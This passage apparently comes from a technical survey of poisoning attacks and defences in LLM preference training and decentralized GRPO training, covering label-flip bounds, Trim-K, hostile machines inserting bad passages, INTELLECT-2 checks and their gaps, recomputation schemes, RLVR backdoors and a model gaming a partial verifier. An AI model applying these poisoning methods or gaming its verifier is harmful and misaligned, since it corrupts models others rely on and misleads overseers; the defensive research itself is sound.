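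(q − p) / (1 − 2p)

Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer A and the flip rate p is 10%. Random flips lower the observed share to 74%, and the correction returns it to exactly 80%.

An attacker with the same number of flips can concentrate them. Suppose a dataset has ten questions with 100 votes each, all split 80 to 20 in favour of A. Ten per cent of the votes is 100 flips, and 31 are enough to reverse one question, so the attacker can reverse three. On each of those, A now has 49% of the votes. The correction changes this to 48.75%, slightly further from the true 80%. For any p below one half, the corrected share is above 50% only if the observed share is, so the correction cannot restore a majority that the attacker has overturned. On the seven untouched questions, it raises A's share from a correct 80% to 87.5%.

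*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves that, for policies built from weighted sums of features, rDPO's error under random label flips shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs. When an adversary inspects the data and chooses which labels to flip, part of the error remains however much data the learner has.

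Random noise can help the attacker. Some systems protect raters' privacy by flipping each vote with a known probability p before storing it, and the learner compensates by scaling up every vote by 1/(1 − 2p). If the attacker changes votes after the flipping, the learner scales up the false votes too. With p = 25%, this doubles the guaranteed limit on the attacker's effect. An attacker who changes votes before the flipping gains nothing from it.

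### Coverage and the exponent of ε

The remaining error depends on the coverage of the data. A pair of answers provides evidence about a feature, such as rudeness, only if the answers differ in it. A dataset has uniform coverage if the average squared difference between paired answers is at least some number ξ > 0 for every feature and every combination of features.

Suppose ξ = 10% of the pairs differ in rudeness and an attacker can flip ε = 1% of all labels. If the attacker flips labels only on those pairs, 10% of the evidence about rudeness becomes false. The error in the weight for rudeness is then roughly ε/ξ = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. For a fixed ξ, halving ε halves the error.

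Without uniform coverage, rudeness might differ in only 1% of the pairs. The attacker can then flip all of them, and no method can recover the correct weight. A guarantee is still possible if it counts each feature's error less when the feature is rare in the data. In this simplified example, that means multiplying the error by √ξ, which gives

√ξ · ε/ξ = ε/√ξ

The attacker does the most damage by targeting a feature that differs in a fraction ξ = ε of the pairs. A more common feature has more honest labels, and a rarer one contributes less to the weighted error. At ξ = ε the weighted error is √ε, so the exponent of ε falls from 1 with uniform coverage to 1/2 without it.

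Zhou and colleagues prove bounds with these exponents for reward models. Under uniform coverage, a policy's shortfall from the best policy is of order

ε/(γξ) + √(log(1/δ)/n)/(γξ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The number γ falls as the possible differences in reward grow, because a rater who almost always prefers one answer reveals little about the size of the difference.

Under the weaker assumption, the shortfall depends on √ε/γ and on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The learner evaluates each policy by its worst case over all reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, then chooses the best, which steers it away from policies that rely on poorly covered features. DPO lacks this safeguard, so its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the model could learn rather than a single good one.

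If 1% of labels are corrupted (ε = 0.01), an error of order ε is 0.01 and an error of order √ε is 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the √ε error to 0.01 would require lowering the corrupted share to 0.01%, or one label in 10,000.

The same exponents appear in work where the adversary can replace whole records, not just labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) studies this problem for a single learner. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several agents with their own preferences.

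With several agents, the learner aims for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The learner has to know what each agent would get by deviating as well as what it gets at the equilibrium, so Nika and colleagues require "unilateral coverage", where the data cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. They measure error as the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone.

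| Result | Required coverage | Error from corruption | With 1% corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, labels only | Uniform | ε | 0.01 |
| Zhou and colleagues, labels only | One good policy | √ε | 0.1 |
| Mandal et al., first method | Not uniform | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Nika and colleagues, several agents | Uniform | Almost ε | Slightly above 0.01 |
| Nika and colleagues, several agents | Unilateral | √ε | 0.1 |

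According to Nika and colleagues, Mandal et al. have a second method that improves ε^(1/4) to √ε. Zhou and colleagues found an error in the proof of Mandal et al.'s bound for uniform coverage. The bound should include a factor of 1/γ.

The theorems show how the error grows with ε, but they don't guarantee that a real model is safe at 1% corruption, because the bounds also depend heavily on their constants. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, 1/γ can be about 5. With d features of the size the theorem allows, ξ can't exceed 1/d. Even if the remaining constant is only 1, Zhou and colleagues' bound for 1% corruption under uniform coverage exceeds 2, the largest possible loss, once there are 40 features, and a language model's internal representation has thousands.

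Computation is another obstacle, because Nika and colleagues' first two algorithms would take too long to run on large problems. They reach √ε with a faster algorithm by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind in which the agents may coordinate their choices.

### A budget of flips in live feedback

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies live training. The learner runs one episode at a time, and a rater compares each episode with a fixed reference episode. An adversary sees the rater's honest answer and may flip it, up to C times over T episodes. The learner is given C or an upper limit on it, and gets only one answer per episode, so it can't check an answer by asking again.

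A flipped label does the most damage when the comparison involves features the learner still knows little about. Ni and Lai's method gives such comparisons less weight, which limits how far any one label can move the estimate. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't influence the weight.

The method is designed for tasks where rare bad outcomes matter. It judges a policy by its average reward over the worst share w of episodes, for example the worst 10%. If the learner already knows how actions affect the environment, its regret is of order

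(d/κ)·√(T/w) + d·C/(κ·w)

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features, and κ measures how strongly the raters' answers respond to small differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels, and the second grows in proportion to the number of flips.

With d = 5, κ = 0.2 and w = 1 (all episodes count), each flip adds 25 to the bound. Over 10,000 episodes, the honest term is 2,500, so 100 flips double the bound. If only the worst tenth of episodes counts, each flip adds 250, and 32 flips are enough to double the bound. Each flip has a larger effect because each bad episode counts ten times as much in the average, and the adversary can concentrate its flips on comparisons that affect those episodes.

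Like the bandit bounds, this guarantee is weak when a constant share of labels is false. If the adversary flips 1% of all labels, the bound in this example allows a loss of 0.25 per episode indefinitely. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method had consistently lower regret than a robust version without the weights.

### DPO with a budget of flips

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) built a defence from the calculation behind their label-flipping attack. In simple models, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, equal to β times the distance between the two answers' features. Swapping the answers doesn't change that distance, so the defender can calculate it from the poisoned data without knowing which labels are false.

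The Trim-K defence assumes that the attacker flips at most K labels. It removes the K pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most, without trying to identify which labels are false, and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives these K less weight, with the least for the pair that could do the most damage.

Suppose that flipping a label shifts the total gradient by 2 for ten of 100 pairs and by 0.5 for the other 90. An attacker who flips ten labels can shift the average gradient by up to 10 × 2/100 = 0.2. Trimming the ten pairs with the larger effect reduces this maximum to 10 × 0.5/90, or about 0.06.

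But removing the ten pairs also removes honest information. In the example, Yang and colleagues' simplest bound allows this loss to shift the gradient by up to 0.25, so the total guarantee is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.2 for ordinary DPO. Trimming gives a worse guarantee in general, because the bound on the lost information already includes the whole shift that the attacker could have caused without trimming. Trimming can still help if the remaining pairs train the model in roughly the same way as the full dataset. Yang and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't rank the methods, so the argument for trimming depends on experiments.

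One study trained simple models on 160,000 pairs from a public dataset after flipping 30% of the labels, then measured how far each resulting policy was from one trained with DPO on unflipped labels. A distance of 0 means the two policies behave identically on the test answers.

| Attack | Training method | Distance from the clean policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips the pairs with the largest possible effect | DPO | 0.155 |
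| | Soft version | 0.064 |
| | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Steers towards a target policy | DPO with a penalty | 0.130 |
| | Soft version with a penalty | 0.123 |
| | Trim-K with a penalty | 0.118 |

The penalty in the lower half discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. This makes the learned policy more stable, but also keeps it from learning everything in the honest data.

In the first attack, the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes, so no false labels are left and the remaining distance comes only from the lost data. The second attack is more informative because the attacker flips labels to serve their own goal. Trimming then reduced the distance by only 9% compared with the penalty alone. An attacker who knows the rule would avoid the pairs that Trim-K removes and flip those just below the cut-off. The theorem covers this attacker, but only with the loose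 bound above.

The defender also has to choose K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method needlessly discards honest data. In tests on three datasets, Trim-K and the soft version, both with the penalty, stayed closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO did when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than it prevented. Most of the successful backdoors in the previous section needed no more than 5% of the pairs, so this defence may be least useful against the attacks that are easiest to carry out.

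## Training language models across untrusted machines

When developers train a language model with a verifier instead of preference labels, they usually use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same question. Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction" because it uses no outside preference labels. This rules out only one kind of attack. They also assume that the developer can trust the computers that generate the answers, but some projects now give that work to strangers.

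### How GRPO scores a group of answers

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

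Suppose the model writes four answers and two are right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one answer is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore gets more credit than a common one. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

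### A correct reward for a poisoned answer

Generating the answers takes most of the computation. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), it took about 4.5 times as much as the training. The answers are short pieces of text, so computers in different places can generate them and exchange them over the internet.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies an attack on a system in which several machines each train a copy of the model. The machines generate answers and send them to one another, and each machine runs the verifier on all the answers itself. A hostile machine therefore can't misreport a reward and can only choose what text to send.

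A hostile machine can corrupt training by sending responses that reach the right final answer but contain a bad passage. The verifier checks only the final answer, so it rewards these responses. The advantage is a single number for the whole response, so training reinforces the bad passage along with the correct reasoning around it. A verifier that also scores some intermediate steps wouldn't solve the problem unless it checked every word.

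The defences from earlier sections don't help here. A vote or a median can't improve the reward, because honest machines already agree on it and it is correct. A filter for false gradients has none to remove, because the machines exchange text and compute their own gradients.

In the main experiments, one of four machines was hostile, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Every training step used 32 questions, with 12 answers to each. Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks and two defences.

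| What the hostile machine promoted | Result without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Failed until about step 50 |
| Use of the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

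Nearly every answer contained the irrelevant phrase after as few as 40 steps. The false sum did more damage because it often led honest models to wrong final answers, and their accuracy fell sharply on new questions that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

Blagoev and colleagues tried keeping the correct answers secret from the machines against two attacks, but it made little difference because an attacker can usually work out the answers using the model being trained. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one used with reward models, gave hardly any protection and slowed honest learning.

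### Whole groups and parts of groups

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if answers of different lengths count equally, training reinforces a bad passage whenever the answers that contain it score above the group's average. A hostile machine that always answers correctly can use this to spread a bad passage as long as some honest answers are wrong. If every answer in the group is right, training neither spreads the passage nor removes it.

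Blagoev and colleagues measure the strength of the push as the poisoned share of the group multiplied by the advantage of a poisoned answer. If the poisoned share is x and all the honest answers are wrong, this comes to

√(x(1 − x))

The push is strongest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.5, but it is still 0.43 at x = 1/4 and 0.4 at x = 1/5. It weakens as the honest models improve. With a quarter of the group poisoned, it falls to 0.23 once 40% of the honest answers are right. Attacks on a larger, 3-billion-parameter model mostly took longer to succeed, which fits this calculation.

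How many hostile machines a system can tolerate depends on how it divides the work. If all machines answer the same questions, each supplies some of the answers in every group. The poisoned share of a group is no larger than the hostile share of the machines, and the bad answers compete with honest ones. In this arrangement, the attack with the irrelevant phrase failed when Blagoev and colleagues lowered the hostile share far enough.

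If each machine answers its own questions, it supplies whole groups of answers. A hostile machine then also controls the answers that its poisoned ones are compared with, so it can make the poisoned ones stand out. Having fewer hostile machines reduces the number of poisoned groups, but each poisoned group still pushes the model as strongly as before. The honest groups don't counteract this at first, because none of their answers contain the bad passage. In this arrangement, the attack with the false sum worked almost as well when the hostile share was lower.

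The two tests used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the division of work matters. But the calculation applies to any bad passage, and by that calculation, spreading each question over many machines is better. It also helps if the machines can't choose their own questions. The false-sum attack needed questions in which 2 and 2 naturally come up, so it was possible only when the hostile machine could choose its own questions.

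### Checking probabilities and asking a judge

The probability check works when all the machines have identical copies of the model. In these experiments, the model always generated one of the 50 tokens to which it assigned the highest probability. A machine that receives an answer runs it through its own copy once and rejects it if any token isn't among the 50 most likely at that point.

This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library, which the model would almost never produce on its own. It didn't stop the false sum, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", even if its probability is low. The long answers also passed, since the model had written them and the attacker had only selected them.

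The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge. It reads each answer, writes any criticism, and accepts or rejects the answer. A rejected answer gets a reward of 0 even if its result is correct. The judge had 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the models it protected, though Blagoev and colleagues argue that training a larger model wouldn't require a larger judge.

They tested several judges on 100 poisoned answers of each of two kinds, and on high-quality honest solutions from the dataset.

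| Judge | Accepted with a false sum | Accepted with an irrelevant phrase | Accepted honest solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| The same, without written criticism | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge used in the training experiments caught nearly all the poison but also rejected a quarter of the good answers. Suppose a group has twelve right answers, three of them poisoned with the irrelevant phrase. At these rates, the poisoned share of the accepted answers falls from 25% to 1.6%, but about two of the nine honest answers get a reward of 0, and training then discourages them. This mainly slows learning if the judge's mistakes are random, but if it consistently rejects some honest style of reasoning, the model will learn to avoid that style.

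The largest judge was much better at accepting honest answers, but it also accepted 37% of answers with the irrelevant phrase. Its criticism often didn't mention the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

In training, the false sum spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it, although the judge accepted only 1.54% of such answers. GRPO's advantage calculation may partly explain the spread. If a hostile machine supplies a group of twelve answers and the judge accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of 3.3. At an acceptance rate of 1.54%, about 17% of groups of twelve independent answers would contain at least one accepted answer.

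Neither defence stopped the long answers. Capping answer length would limit the damage, but the cap has to suit the task because some questions need long answers. Blagoev and colleagues also tried using the model being trained as its own judge, but it ended up accepting everything because it was rewarded for solving problems, not for detecting poison.

None of the attackers in these experiments tried to evade a defence. An attacker who expects a judge could add text designed to make it accept the answer. Blagoev and colleagues left this possibility for future work. The low acceptance rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the judge, and a real attacker might do much better.

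### How INTELLECT-2 checks strangers' work

INTELLECT-2 was a project to train a language model with 32 billion parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. The participants' untrusted machines only generated answers, which trusted validators checked before a trusted cluster used them for training. In each round, the model generated 16 answers to each of 256 questions.

The validators made several kinds of check:

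- **The right model.** Each machine sends a compact record of the model's internal activity as it wrote the answer. A validator runs the finished text through the model and compares the results. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. *TOPLOC* (2025), which describes the method, reports that the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. In its tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.
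- **Honest sampling.** If a cheaper model writes the text and the correct model only processes it afterwards, too many tokens have a very low probability under the correct model. Validators look for this pattern. They also reject an answer that stops at a point where the model had a probability of 10% or less of stopping, since shorter answers are cheaper to produce.
- **Assigned questions.** A formula based on the machine's address and the training step determines which questions it gets, so it can't pick easy ones.
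- **Plausible numbers.** Reported rewards and advantages must lie within set limits.

The last check is weak protection against false rewards, because a machine that reports a 1 for a wrong answer stays within the limits. Strangers' machines ran the code that the model wrote for programming tasks, and the limits are the only check on reported rewards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe. The trusted side could close this gap by running the verifier itself, which should take little compute for most maths problems.

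Validators check only a random sample of the submitted files. A machine caught breaking the rules pays a penalty and has to leave. If validators check one file in ten, a machine that cheats in every file has a 90% chance of being caught within 22 files, but most of its earlier files will already have entered the training data. This is a good deterrent for someone who wants to be paid for work they haven't done, but it is weaker against an attacker who cares more about the model than the payment, especially if they can rejoin under another name.

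The checks also don't clearly cover the attacks that Blagoev and colleagues studied. They may miss a short inserted phrase, which adds only a few unlikely tokens to a long answer. If a machine generates many genuine answers and sends only some of them, each one passes as the model's own work. The machines also report advantages, which are calculated from a whole group of answers, so each machine presumably supplies whole groups, and this arrangement gives a hostile machine more control.

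### Recomputation with one honest machine

A stricter check is to repeat the work exactly. If everyone knows the model, the question and the random numbers used in sampling, an honest machine can produce only one answer. Blagoev and colleagues note that rejecting every other answer would stop all their attacks, though they didn't build such a system.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) checks work done on untrusted machines without repeating it all on a trusted computer, which would defeat the purpose of using other people's machines. It gives the same job to two or more untrusted machines, and a referee, which may be the customer's own small computer, steps in only if the results differ. The customer gets the correct result if at least one machine is honest.

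Suppose two machines each run the same 8,000 training steps and report different final models. They started from the same model, so there must be a first step at which their results differ. The referee finds it as follows:

1. Each machine sends short fingerprints, called hashes, of 20 models saved during the run, one every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that doesn't match.
2. Both machines repeat those 400 steps and send fingerprints for every 20 steps, then repeat the 20 steps in question and send one for every step. This identifies the step where they first differ.
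3. Within that step, the machines send fingerprints for each operation, such as the multiplication of two matrices. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. If they disagree about the result of that operation, the referee computes it and rejects the machine that got it wrong. Disagreements about the operation itself or its inputs are easier to settle, by looking at the agreed program and the earlier fingerprints.

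The machines have to repeat only 420 of the 8,000 steps, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

The referee can check the disputed operation instead of just counting votes, so nine dishonest machines can't outvote one honest one. If all the machines are dishonest, the referee will still accept one of their results, and if they all report the same false result, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues warn that machines in the same data centre might collude or fail together.

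The method also requires honest machines to get bit-for-bit identical results. Ordinary graphics processors often don't, because they round after each operation and may add numbers in different orders. Unless the order is fixed, two honest machines could get different results and each appear dishonest. For example, with rounding to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but adding the two 0.4s first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101.

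Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that makes operations run in a fixed order. With it, training a model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on a powerful graphics processor and 374% longer on an older, smaller one. Two powerful machines doing the same job with the library use about 3.3 times as much machine time in total as running it once without checks. A cryptographic proof of correct computation would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. But the library worked only on a single processor per machine, and large models need many, so how much it would slow training for a model the size of INTELLECT-2 is unknown.

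### Fixing the randomness in advance

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need identical results. A language model can choose its next token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. In this system, a trusted coordinator determines these numbers in advance. An untrusted machine uses them to write an answer and sends only the text. The trainer then uses the same numbers to work out which token its own copy of the model would have chosen at each point.

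Honest machines with different graphics processors matched the trainer at about 98.6% of the points where the model wasn't nearly certain of the next token. A heavily compressed version of the model matched at only about 85%. The system rejects answers that match at less than 90% of these points and pays only for matching tokens.

Where the trainer's token differs from the one an untrusted machine submitted, training reinforces or discourages the trainer's token. A phrase the machine inserted stays in the text as context for later tokens, but training doesn't directly reinforce it. The machine also can't keep generating answers to the same question until it gets one that suits it, because the random numbers are fixed. Its only remaining option is to withhold a whole group of answers and lose the payment.

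Fanucci and El Hassani used the system to train a 9-billion-parameter model on answers from 161 accounts on an open network. The trainer replaced 1.21% of the tokens, and the model improved on all eight tests they report. This shows that the method works with a varied set of real machines, but it isn't evidence that the system resists attack, since nobody is known to have tried to poison the model. Fanucci and El Hassani say they can't guarantee that they will detect a forger who stays within the limits. Such a forger can still change some tokens, which affects the rest of the answer and therefore the advantage the trainer applies to its own choices.

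### When the verifier is wrong

Even exact recomputation shows only that a machine ran the agreed program. If the questions are poisoned or the verifier is faulty, every honest machine will reproduce the same bad result. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, found that poisoned data making up less than 2% of the training set can implant hidden harmful behaviour without changing the verifier.

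A faulty verifier can ruin training without any attacker. As the section on corrupt states explained, no one can tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues also studied how such errors grow. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, two wrong answers that the verifier accepts and one that it rejects. The three accepted answers each have an advantage of +0.58, so the two wrong ones together get twice as much reinforcement as the correct one. Their share of the reinforcement grows as they become more common.

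The outcome also depends on which features the answers share. If correct and wrongly accepted answers share features that rejected ones lack, learning from the correct answers can make the wrongly accepted ones more likely too. In other cases, it can make them rarer.

In a simulation with a simple policy, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. At 10%, the reward and the share of correct answers both rose. At 30%, the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout, even though the reward kept rising. A learner can therefore improve despite some verifier errors, but these percentages apply only to that simulation.

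They then trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct, so training would have looked almost perfect to anyone who saw only the reward. This is an extreme case, because the hint made cheating unusually easy.

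Audits reversed the result. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct, and Moya and colleagues used this information to make wrong answers less likely while trying not to slow the rise in accepted answers. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Their mathematical guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model produces, so the result with a quarter is encouraging but comes only from experiment. A program could do the audits in this task because the rules determine the whole correct sequence. For tasks without such rules, the developer would need people or another trusted source to judge the answers, which the verifier was supposed to make unnecessary.
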